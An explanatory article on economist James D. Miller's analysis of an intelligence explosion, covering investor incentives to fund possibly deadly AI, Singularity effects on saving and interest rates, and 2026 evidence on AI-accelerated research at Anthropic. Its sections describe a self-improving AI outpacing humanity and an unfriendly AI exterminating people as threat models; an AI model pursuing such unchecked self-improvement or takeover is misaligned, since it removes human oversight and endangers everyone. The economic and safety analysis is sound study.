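# James D. Miller on the Economics of an Intelligence Explosion and Unfriendly AI

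## Who is James D. Miller, and what kind of Singularity does he have in mind?

James D. Miller is an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts who asks how people and firms would behave if they thought machines might soon surpass human intelligence. His CV lists a law degree from Stanford (1992), a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago (1997) and a post at Smith since 1996. In 2008 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Jose, where he argued that merely expecting a Singularity would change how people save and invest, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Expectation of Machine Intelligence Could Change Social Behavior, Says Economist* (2008). That year he also wrote a guest post, "Billion Dollar Bots", for an online debate about how fast an AI could improve itself. The debate was between Robin Hanson, an economist who became Miller's chief critic, and Eliezer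 Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to persuade Miller that the shift to superhuman AI could be very fast.

Miller makes most of his argument in *Singularity Rising*, a 2012 book for general readers, and *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, a chapter published the same year in Springer's academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. His later papers deal more with an AI's goals than with investors. They include one on a "rationally addicted" superintelligence (2018), one with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on a machine whose preferences are inconsistent over time (2019), and one with Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström on a machine that alters its own utility function, the formal ranking of outcomes that it pursues (2020). In *James Miller*, the notes to a later podcast, Khan reports that Miller gives a 10% chance that humans become immortal, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil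 predicts, and a 90% chance that AI pushes them aside while it consumes the planet's resources.

A Singularity is the point at which machine or enhanced human intelligence transforms civilisation beyond recognition. Miller thinks it could come from computers smarter than people or from people much smarter than they are now, according to Technology Liberation Front's *James Miller on the economics of the singularity* (2012). He reasons that the brain is a kind of organic computer and that artificial computers keep getting more powerful under Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), so machines should eventually overtake brains. Since economic output comes from human brains, more brainpower could yield output that nobody can now imagine.

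The book describes several such futures. *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising* (Danaylov, 2013) lists, among others, a merger of people and machines, drugs that raise their users' IQs and add a percentage point to world growth, and billions of cheap AIs that drive wages almost to nothing while investors get rich. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that Miller never says which path he thinks likely, though Miller is confident that one of them will arrive and calls Kurzweil's date of 2045 "robust".

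The path to the Singularity that matters most for Miller's economics is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human mental work. If an AGI rapidly improved itself to far beyond the human level, that would be an intelligence explosion, or "foom", a word Miller takes from Yudkowsky. His chapter uses "foom" more narrowly, for an explosion that also destroys the value of money. A firm's attempt to build an AGI can also end in "riches", where it succeeds and money keeps its value, or "unsuccessful", where it fails. An AI is friendly if its goals are good for humanity and unfriendly if they are not, even if it has no ill will. Miller treats the damage from an unfriendly AI as a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside a transaction, as pollution does. He treats preventing that damage as a public good, which benefits people whether or not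 they paid for it and which markets therefore undersupply.

### The self-improving machine

In MIRI's interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Miller quotes a passage from the book that describes the explosion as a loop. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a charity for research on friendly AI.) The loop starts with an AI of about human ability that aims to improve its own mind. It searches its source code for a possible enhancement, makes a copy of itself with the change added, and tests whether the copy is smarter. If so, the copy takes over and searches its own code. Because it is smarter, it finds improvements that its predecessor could not have found, and the cycle repeats. By the end, Miller writes in the chapter, the machine may be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above ants.

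In the book, the whole ascent takes only "weeks, days, or even hours", and Overcoming Bias gives Miller's three reasons for thinking so. The first is nanotechnology. Factories that build copies of themselves on a molecular scale might double in number every hour, so one factory would become nearly 17 million in a day, and an AI that had such factories would not have to wait years for new hardware. The second is that a chimpanzee and the mathematician John von Neumann are close together on a scale of all possible minds, though people think of them as opposite extremes. A process that has climbed as far as the chimpanzee may therefore need only a short further step to pass von Neumann. The third is that evolution has trouble coordinating changes, whereas an AI could use materials and structures for its brain that evolution could never have reached.

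The narrow gap between chimpanzee and genius, and the designs that evolution missed, suggest that there is a lot of room above the human level, but not how long an AI would take to get there. Of the three reasons, only nanotechnology bears directly on speed, and it assumes that the AI already has, or can quickly invent, a technology that nobody had in 2012. Hanson could not see how the three together imply that one human-level AI would become more powerful than the rest of the world combined in a matter of weeks.

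### What a foom does to money

For an economist the interesting feature of such an event is that it could wipe out every earlier investment at once. Miller admits that the assumption would normally seem crazy to his colleagues, and also that it "powers most of my results". He defends it with a list of ways in which a foom could leave people no better off for having invested beforehand:

- Humanity is extinct.
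- Scarcity has ended.
- Whoever holds power afterwards distributes wealth without regard to who owned what before.
- Everyone has become so rich that any fortune from the past is trivial.
- All sentient beings have merged into one consciousness.
- The world has become too weird for money, for example because people have turned into inert mathematical abstractions.

Any one of these is enough. More generally, a share bought today will have value in twenty years only if certain economic and political links survive until then, such as courts that still enforce the claim and goods that still have a price. A Singularity would bring so much change that it might well break them.

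The list includes both paradise and extinction because the assumption concerns what an old investment is worth, not whether people are happy. Miller claims only a significant chance that a Singularity would dissolve property rights, while in the model a foom dissolves them with certainty. These claims are consistent because the model counts an AGI that remakes society but leaves money its value under riches. This means the list can show that a foom is conceivable in several ways, but its probability has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from the argument about speed.

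### Hanson's objection

Hanson doubts that a lone AI could out-innovate the rest of the world. Miller reports the objection in his book, in a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes. Some villains in the James Bond films own a private island where a small staff develops weapons more terrible than any army has. This is implausible because weapons development takes a great deal of time and resources, and a few henchmen, even under an evil genius, will not out-innovate all the other weapons developers in the world. A lone AI would likewise be in an innovation race against all of humanity, and to produce an intelligence explosion it would have to "finish before humanity completes its next stride". Miller grants that an AI only a little brighter than von Neumann would have no chance of doing this, but he thinks a sufficiently smart one could.

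So the dispute is about what happens while the AI is between "a little brighter than von Neumann" and "sufficiently smart". During that time, it is one more excellent researcher in a world that already has many, and it has to become sufficiently smart through self-improvement before others catch up. Miller could answer that the AI needs to beat mankind only at improving itself, that it can read what everyone else publishes, and that software, unlike an evil genius, can be in many places at once. This answer has some force, but running the copies requires computers, which other people own and which take time to build.

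In his comment on the chapter, Hanson objected that Miller imagines a single public firm developing an entire system in one go and succeeding so quickly that nobody else can react. When MIRI asked him to elaborate, he described an industry in which each firm makes a small part of the product, competes with several others to make that part, and improves it by only a small fraction with each innovation. AI would then arrive gradually, giving rivals time to copy and customers and governments time to respond.

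In his reply in the same 2013 interview, Miller conceded that the chapter's analysis becomes worthless if one discounts the possibility of a foom far enough. He also accepted that an intelligence explosion would be a sharp break with all earlier technology, so an "outside view", a forecast based on how comparable things have gone before, favours Hanson. But largely because of Yudkowsky, he still saw a significant chance that an AGI would go from human level to something orders of magnitude smarter within days. He argued that intelligence is a "reflective superpower" that can be turned on its own workings, and that for a mind made of code that is easy to alter and test, there is probably some threshold above which it could foom.

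His interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, added that there is more than one outside view. Yudkowsky had argued from the growth of brains in human evolution that an AGI would lead to an explosion, and Muehlhauser suggested treating each comparison as one model and combining the models' forecasts. That is sensible advice, but the evolutionary example helps Miller less than it may seem to, because human ancestors did not redesign their own brains. Their history may indicate how much a better brain is worth, but it can hardly settle whether a self-redesigning machine needs days or decades.

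### The pace in 2026

Neither man had data on the loop in 2012. Some exists now because AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and states that this has not happened and is not inevitable. In September 2026 it published a measure of progress towards that point in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that "led" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, still under human supervision. About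 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company in August.

That is a share of the work, not its speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the fraction of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research it delivers per unit of computing power, and notes that there is no agreed measure for the automation of AI research as a whole.

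The closest look at speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

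At double the pace, a year's progress takes six months, which is still far from Miller's days or hours. The speedup has happened with people in charge and rival labs close by, which is nearer to what Hanson expected. But Hanson's firms each made one small part, whereas a company such as Anthropic trains a complete general-purpose model and uses it to make the next. The loop Miller described exists, though people are still part of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

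The best current argument against a sudden jump is that a loop of this kind need not explode. Suppose the first rewrite makes an AI 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every version is smarter than the last and finds something its predecessor missed, just as in Miller's story, and yet the machine never gets more than about 21% better than it was at the start. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, and C the capability of the models. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress speeds up by itself, with no additional people or chips, only if

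(elasticity of research progress to A) + (elasticity of research progress to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1,

where "research progress" is the rate at which A improves. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is steadily exponential; below 1 it fizzles out. The first term captures whether past discoveries make new ones harder or easier, and in industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1. The product is Miller's loop: better algorithms make better models, which find better algorithms. His story gives a reason to think that the product is positive. An explosion needs it to be large enough to make up for ideas that get harder to find.

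It also has to stay large. Miller's AI tests an improved copy of itself as though the test took no computing power, but labs use much of theirs on experiments, and a shortage of chips, data or human judgement could weaken the loop just as it starts. Using figures available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since AI agents that write code arrived. This effect has been growing recently, and they do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

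## How would expecting a Singularity change saving, investment and interest rates?

Miller's argument at the 2008 Singularity Summit works even if no Singularity comes. "Long before there is a singularity, people will come to expect it," he said, according to Priya Ganapati's report for Wired, which the blog *Documenting the Coming Singularity* reproduced that November. He thought it very likely that this could happen within 20 years.

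### Households and governments

People save for retirement largely to provide for a frail old age. Someone who expects a Singularity before then may think that by 70 they will be rich, rejuvenated or dead, or that money will no longer buy anything. A pension is of little use in any of these cases, so Miller predicted that believers would save less. In *Expecting the Future*, a chapter on how forecasts of AI shape present behaviour, Miller (2023) again gives extreme wealth and catastrophe as reasons to save less. A person who sees a 50% chance that savings will still matter at 70 has about half the usual reason to save the next dollar, but being old and poor is bad enough that few such people would stop saving altogether.

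Training is also a kind of saving, since students give up income now to earn more later. The 2023 chapter suggests that young people may invest less in education if they think AI will make their skills obsolete before they reach middle age. The effect would be strongest for long training. A surgeon who starts to practise independently at 34 normally has thirty years to recover the cost of her training, but she would have only six if machines could operate better than people by the time she was 40. A one-year course might still pay for itself in that time.

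Expecting a good Singularity should increase spending on safety. Miller told the Summit that believers would pay for safer cars, and for machines that make jobs such as construction less dangerous, in order to live until the Singularity. He also expected them to press governments for more defence spending. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years but gives a 10% chance to a Singularity that would let her live another 1,000. Her expected remaining life is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 136 years, so she would lose more than three times as many expected years in a fatal crash as she would without that chance. A person who expects an unfriendly AI to kill everyone has less reason than usual to buy a safer car, but as much reason as an optimist to stop saving.

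The Kurzweil Library also lists higher interest rates and different mortgages among Miller's predictions. If people save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay higher interest. A borrower who expects to be rich in fifteen years would like small mortgage payments now and large ones later, but a lender who suspects that money will be worthless by then wants the large payments first, or a higher rate. The 2023 chapter raises the possibility that politicians will borrow more in anticipation of an AI boom, which could push rates up further.

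### A slowdown before the explosion

Firms would also have to shorten their investment horizons. Danaylov lists a scenario from Miller's book in which businesses rethink their investments because they expect intense creative destruction, with new products and firms wiping out old ones. For example, a factory that needs twelve years to earn back its cost is a bad investment if its owner expects it to be obsolete in eight.

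Miller applied similar reasoning to AI development, which he argued might slow just before an expected explosion if investors think that people who did not invest will gain or lose as much as they do, according to Overcoming Bias's summary. Suppose an AI firm needs money for its last stage of work, and everybody expects success either to make all of humanity immensely rich or to kill it. If the firm succeeds, someone who invested $10,000 gets the same outcome as a neighbour who spent $10,000 on a holiday, but the neighbour has also had the holiday. If enough people reason this way, the firm runs out of money during that last stage.

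A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that investors normally invest to benefit more than non-investors, and are unlikely to stop wanting this. That is true, but the argument depends on whether owning shares will still give anyone an advantage. If property rights have a fair chance of surviving, shares are worth having and the slowdown weakens. It weakens further if the firm earns good money from its earlier products, or if a government funds the work for military reasons.

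Investment showed no sign of slowing in 2026. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin, an economist, described people in San Francisco moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, on the belief that another Industrial Revolution is near. Meta had just issued a bond of about $27 billion, which he believed was the largest investment-grade bond in history. This does not refute Miller, because his prediction applies only when investors expect an explosion that treats owners and non-owners alike, and Meta's lenders presumably expect to be repaid and to have a use for the money.

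### The interest-rate formula

Miller's talk gave the direction in which interest rates would move but not the size of the change. For that there is a textbook formula, the Ramsey rule, which is much older than his argument. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied it to AI. In words:

real rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of catastrophe + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

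It comes from asking what would persuade someone to lend. Giving up a little consumption today costs the lender u′(c₀), the value of the last bit consumed this year. Next year the loan returns 1 + r times as much, and each bit is then worth u′(c₁). The lender discounts this for impatience, by a factor β slightly below 1, and for the chance δ of not being there to enjoy it. Lending is just worthwhile when

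u′(c₀) = β(1 − δ)(1 + r)u′(c₁).

Suppose that each 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra unit of consumption by γ%. The number γ measures aversion to uneven consumption. The higher it is, the less an extra dollar is worth to a rich person compared with a poor person. If consumption grows at rate g, the condition becomes 1 + r = (1 + g)^γ / [β(1 − δ)], which for small percentages is approximately r = ρ + δ + γg, where ρ is the rate of impatience.

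With impatience of 1%, no risk of catastrophe, an aversion of 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 1% + 0 + 1 × 2% = 3%. If people come to expect growth of 10%, the rate rises to 11%, and a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe raises it further to 13%. Chow and colleagues use growth of 30% a year as their benchmark for AI that goes well, which gives a rate of 31% with no risk of catastrophe. At a real rate of 3%, a promise of $100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, sells for about $74, compared with $29 at 13%.

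Hope and fear therefore both raise interest rates in the formula, and their effects add together, because investors who expect paradise and investors who expect extinction are both reluctant to lend. "Catastrophe" here means any event after which repayment is of no use to the lender, so it includes every version of Miller's foom, even the pleasant ones. It does not include a disaster that leaves people alive but poor while bonds still pay. Fear of that kind of disaster lowers interest rates, because people want to own bonds that will pay them when they are poor.

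The growth term's effect on interest rates is less certain than the catastrophe term's. Uncertainty about growth makes people save as a precaution, which in the standard version of the formula subtracts half of γ² times the variance of growth from the rate. With γ at 4 and a standard deviation of ten percentage points, this lowers the rate by eight percentage points. Chow and colleagues also consider people who care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. Growth that raised everyone's consumption equally would not give these people a reason to save less.

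Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People soon have enough of the same goods, but new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. For example, one of Miller's Singularity believers who is desperate to live longer might save hard for an anti-ageing treatment that nobody sells yet. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, but they find that the risk of death raises rates in every model they review.

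### Why people might save more

If property rights survive the Singularity but wages do not, people will live on what they own, so savings will matter more, not less as assumed so far. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which each household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households race to build up wealth beforehand. Even so, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race, because bonds have to compete with assets that also bring a claim on AI labour.

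Maresca has since built a model with the opposite result. According to the financial news outlet Blockworks, the model's risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The results differ because of who benefits from the growth. If AI enriches the owners of risky assets while other people's wages lose value, the people who buy safe bonds may expect to be poorer even as the economy booms, so they will accept a very low return for safety.

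AI shares could attract the same worried savers. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers a household that fears a "negative singularity", in which total consumption rises by 50% but the household's share of it halves, so that its own consumption falls by a quarter. Most of the gains go to the owners of private AI capital, which the household cannot buy. It can buy listed AI shares, whose dividends more than triple in the same event. The household values this so highly that it bids up their price beforehand:

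| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it brings extinction | Price of AI shares, as a multiple of yearly dividends | Price of other shares, same measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction narrows the gap because a hedge is useless to the dead.

AI agents generated everything in this paper except its preface and most of one appendix. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied the outline and a set of automatic tests, and warns in the preface that one proposition is incorrect as written. That proposition concerns whether households would block AI development, not share prices, and the table's figures for other shares do follow from the paper's formula. The paper lacks evidence that investors buy AI shares for this reason. It cites the technology-heavy NASDAQ index,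 which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that part of the difference reflects higher earnings.

### What bond prices show

Chow and colleagues used past data to test the link between growth and interest rates. Their main measure of the real rate is the yield on government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They also used survey forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries, and again found that real rates are higher where expected growth is higher. The survey evidence is stronger, because American inflation-linked yields in their data start in 1999. By 2022, only four year-end yields had a full twenty years of growth after them, and those twenty-year periods overlap almost entirely. No country in such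 data has faced growth of 30% a year, so any estimate of the effect at that level is an extrapolation.

A direct test is to see how yields respond to news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. By the Ramsey rule, good news about AI should raise long-term yields, but they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

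To test whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 random sets of dates. After correcting for the number of bonds, they found that chance would produce changes this large about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time in a window of 30. They then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events. The expected arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group, where chance would produce a change that large less than 1% of the time in the shorter window. The fall around the second group was statistically insignificant.

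So yields fell most when AI seemed to be progressing faster than expected, the opposite of what Miller predicted. Taken literally, with an aversion of 2, the formula implies that each release cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of extinction or a world without scarcity by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to roughly 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of probability. Investors are unlikely to have concluded from three years of AI progress that the economy would grow much more slowly.

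Andrews and Farboodi check whether investors could have become less afraid of a foom by comparing the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds. A foom would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move their prices in proportion and leave the ratio between them unchanged. The ratio did change at maturities of nine years and more, though the evidence is only marginal at the shorter of these maturities. Reduced fear of a foom therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

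Other explanations are consistent with investors expecting faster growth. The gains may go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive, or workers may buy safe bonds because they fear for their wages. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig propose that investors may expect growth to improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. The cost of insuring against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fall around the release of closed models, which only their makers control, and rise around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This fits the idea that yields depend on who will own the gains, since a closed model's profits go to fewer people, but with so few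 releases the evidence is only suggestive.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. At the end of March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation, and thought that borrowing for data centres was probably adding to it. He thought the rate was far too low for investors to be confident of 30% growth soon, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth.

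Even a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion would be hard to detect in the 30-year real interest rate. With impatience again at 1% and aversion at 1, the rate would be about 12% if investors were certain that growth would be 2% for twenty years and then 30% for ten. If they gave this a 50% chance, and otherwise expected 2% growth throughout, the rate would be about 5%. With a 10% chance it would be 3.3%, compared with 3% if they ruled the explosion out. The difference is small because a 10% chance of the bond becoming worthless can lower its price by only about a tenth, which over thirty years adds roughly a third of a percentage point a year to its yield. The same limit applies to a 10% chance of extinction, and an ordinary change in monetary policy could easily hide an increase this small.

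## Why might investors fund an AI that could kill them?

Lenders who fear a foom can ask for higher interest, but they do not decide whether anyone builds the AI that causes it. Shareholders in an AI company have more say, at least as a group. In his 2012 chapter, Miller argues that ordinary self-interested investors would fund a firm that might exterminate humanity as willingly as one that might create a paradise, and that in some circumstances they would prefer the dangerous one.

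Miller focuses on small investors, whose purchases change neither the share price nor what the firm does. He would count even Bill Gates as a small investor in IBM if Gates owned $100 million of its shares. If a share is worth $20 and Gates's purchase pushes the price slightly higher, somebody else sells and the price falls back to $20. But anything that makes the shares less attractive to most small investors lowers the price and makes it harder for the firm to raise money.

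Of the three outcomes in Miller's model, only riches makes a small investor's shares profitable. She loses money if the firm is unsuccessful, and a foom wipes out the value of every investment. She will enjoy a utopian foom, or die in a deadly one, whether or not she owns shares. Miller imagines two research paths, each with a 98% chance of failure, a 1% chance of riches and a 1% chance of a foom, which would be utopian on Path 1 but kill everyone on Path 2. Buying shares gives her the same chances of profit and loss on both paths, so she is equally willing to invest in either. If Path 2 is slightly cheaper, the firm will find it easier to raise money for Path 2.

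Miller considers the objection that a utopia might offer billions of years of bliss, so even a slight influence over the outcome would be worth having. He replies that people with ordinary impatience may not see much difference between fifty years of bliss and an eternity of it. He adds that many people who believe in the Singularity think donations to the Singularity Institute make a good outcome more likely, yet they, like Miller himself, still spend money on holidays, sweets and video games.

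Arithmetic supports Miller's argument, but only for selfish investors. Suppose a woman with 40 years left to live lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion by refusing to invest. She gains a little over one second of expected life, which she would give up for almost any profit. But because eight billion people share the risk, her refusal also saves about eight lives in expectation. Miller calls the assumption of self-interest "probably" unnecessary, which is right if a small investor has no influence on the risk, but his argument depends on that assumption if her influence is one in a billion.

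### A promise nobody would believe

On Paths 3 and 4, Miller lets the firm choose what to do with its AGI. The firm has a 98% chance of failing and a 2% chance of building an AGI, which it can either keep as a profitable product or allow to undergo an intelligence explosion. The explosion would create a utopia on Path 3 and kill everyone on Path 4.

Investors will pay only if they expect the firm to choose riches. On Path 4 they can count on that, because the managers do not want to die. On Path 3 both the managers and the shareholders would prefer paradise to a profitable company, so nobody would believe a promise to choose riches. Investors would get paradise whether or not they paid for it, so each prefers to let others pay.

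Suppose someone has already worked out a framework for writing friendly AI that makes any explosion very likely to be utopian. A firm that uses it is on Path 3 and cannot raise money. Miller concludes that a firm may therefore deliberately make its software incompatible with the framework, to assure investors that it will never want an explosion. An accidental explosion would then be more likely to be deadly.

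This is the most surprising step in the chapter, and it depends on strong assumptions. A friendly AI might respect existing property, and then shareholders would have no reason to fear an intelligence explosion. Friendliness may also be good for business, since customers want a machine that does what they intend. Miller partly allows for this in a footnote, where he says a firm might adopt the framework if it made failure less likely and did not guarantee that a deliberate intelligence explosion would be utopian.

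### Pollution that helps the polluter

Economists usually assume that a polluter is indifferent to the harm it causes, but Miller argues that an AI firm may benefit from the risk of a deadly foom. The firm's shares do better than a government bond if it makes investors rich, and worse if it is unsuccessful. In a foom both are worthless, so an investor is no worse off for having chosen the shares. Turning some of the firm's failures into fooms, without changing the chance of riches, should therefore make the shares more attractive to investors.

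A short formula gives the general rule. Let r be the chance of riches and u the chance of unsuccessful. For each dollar invested, the shares pay S in riches and nothing otherwise, while the bond pays B unless there is a foom. The expected payoffs are rS for the shares and (r + u)B for the bond, so an investor who cares only about expected payoffs prefers the shares when

r/(r + u) > B/S.

A firm's share price does not reflect the chance of a foom, or intelligence explosion. In his comment on the chapter, Hanson explains that share prices reflect expected returns only in cases where money still has value, whereas people care about what happens in every case.

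Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of riches and a 90% chance of failure. If the bond returns $1, the shares must pay more than $10 in riches to beat it. Now suppose the firm changes its plans so that it has an 80% chance of causing a foom and only a 10% chance of failing without one. The probability of riches if there is no foom, r/(r + u), rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the shares need to pay only more than $2. In his 2013 interview with MIRI, Miller describes an extreme version, an "evil alternative" research plan under which every failure destroys humanity. The founder could then truthfully tell investors that no other company's shares were likely to do better. Miller compares the decision to betting that a huge asteroid will miss the Earth. You should be willing to stake everything you have, because you won't be around to pay if you lose.

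Miller's most extreme case is a "shotgun" strategy, named after the way drug companies test huge numbers of compounds in the hope that a few will work. An AI firm could write thousands of self-improving programs and hope that one makes it rich. Path 7, without the shotgun strategy, has a 50% chance of riches and a 50% chance of failure. Path 8, with it, has a 1% chance of each and a 98% chance of a foom. On both paths r/(r + u) is 0.5, so investors choosing between the shares and a bond find the two paths equally attractive. This is also true of cautious investors, who want a larger prize before they will take a risk but want the same prize on both paths.

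### Spending the money instead

An investor can also spend the money now instead of buying the shares or the bond, as Miller expects many believers in a Singularity to do. That option changes the result. The table shows how much the shares must pay per dollar invested, if the outcome is riches, to be worth buying. It assumes that the bond returns $1 and that a dollar is worth the same to the investor now and later.

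| Research path | Riches | Unsuccessful | Foom | Payoff needed to beat the bond | Payoff needed to beat spending now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths 1 and 2 | 1% | 98% | 1% | $99 | $100 |
| Path 3 (the firm chooses paradise) | 0% | 98% | 2% | No payoff is enough | No payoff is enough |
| Path 4 (the firm chooses riches) | 2% | 98% | 0% | $50 | $50 |
| Ordinary risky firm | 10% | 90% | 0% | $10 | $10 |
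| The same firm, with most failures turned into fooms | 10% | 10% | 80% | $2 | $10 |
| Path 7 | 50% | 50% | 0% | $2 | $2 |
| Path 8 | 1% | 1% | 98% | $2 | $100 |

Turning failures into fooms makes the bond worse but leaves the shares as good as they were, since they pay out just as often. The shotgun strategy makes the shares much worse, because they pay out 1% of the time instead of 50%. Paths 7 and 8 look equally good only because Miller holds the bond's return fixed. If everyone expected a 98% chance of a foom, lenders would want a return of $50 instead of $1, and the shares would then have to pay $100.

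So a firm on Path 8 would struggle to raise money from people who understood what it was doing, and would do better with people who did not. Bond yields in 2026 were within their normal range, so lenders were not asking for nearly as much compensation as a large chance of a foom would require. The difficulty of raising money therefore does little to hold back dangerous projects at present.

### Why investors do not simply refuse

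Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Miller for MIRI, objected that investors can stop a dangerous AI project by declining to fund it, whereas their bets have no effect on an asteroid. He asked why they would fund something with a decent chance of destroying everything.

Miller answered with the analogy of a mine that probably contains mithril, the precious metal of Tolkien's novels. Digging might wake a Balrog, a demon that would destroy civilisation. The mine's promoter tells a worried investor that he can replace any one backer, perhaps with people who do not believe in Balrogs. Even if she did stop him, he says, somebody else would dig eventually, if only because armies want mithril. She faces the danger whether or not she invests, so she might as well share the profits. In Miller's view, a selfish investor cares about how much her investment would raise the chance of humanity's end, and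 for most people that increase is zero or close to it.

Part of this answer depends on rival miners, whom Miller treats separately in the chapter. The rest depends on the project having more willing backers than it needs. If a mine needs $1 billion and 1,200 people each offer $1 million, any one of them can withdraw without stopping the work, whereas each could stop it if exactly 1,000 people offered. The promoter's speech is also much less convincing to a pension fund that would put up a third of the money.

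### The people who choose the path

Founders and managers, unlike small investors, decide which path the firm takes. Miller's own argument relies on their caring about the result. Investors distrust the managers on Path 3 because those managers would choose paradise over profit. Managers like that would hardly accept a 98% chance of death on Path 8 to please shareholders who would be just as happy with Path 7.

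Turning failures into fooms would help them raise money, but only in proportion to the danger. The payoff the shares need to beat the bond is (1 − f)/r, where f is the chance of a foom. If the ordinary risky firm in the table shifted two percentage points from failure to foom, the payoff it needed would drop from $10 to $9.80. A founder might accept a 2% chance of killing everyone, but it would barely improve her pitch. To lower the required payoff to $2, she would have to accept an 80% chance. Indifferent investors remove one obstacle to a deadly project, but somebody inside the firm still has to want to pursue it, perhaps because they badly underestimate the risk or expect a rival to take it anyway.

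Hanson accepted Miller's logic but rejected his sudden takeoff. He thought a private firm was more likely than a public one to take on an ambitious, risky AI project, because public firms mostly stick to investments that poorly informed stock speculators can feel confident about. Private firms made 54.5% of American business investment outside housing in 2007, and they seemed to respond 3.5 times as strongly as public firms to changes in investment opportunities. A controlling shareholder manages 83.2% of private firms. Such an owner would probably consider outcomes in which money is worthless, so Hanson suggested that private firms might be the better place for ambitious AI research.

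He is right that a controlling owner has a reason, which a small investor lacks, to care about a foom. But the owner has only one life to lose, and the other eight billion people who might die are still not party to the transaction. This also doesn't solve the problem on Path 3, because a founder with full control is exactly the person outside investors would suspect of giving up their dividends for a utopia.

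### Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

Anthropic now has both kinds of owner. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a public offering that raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share. According to Anthropic (2026), seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

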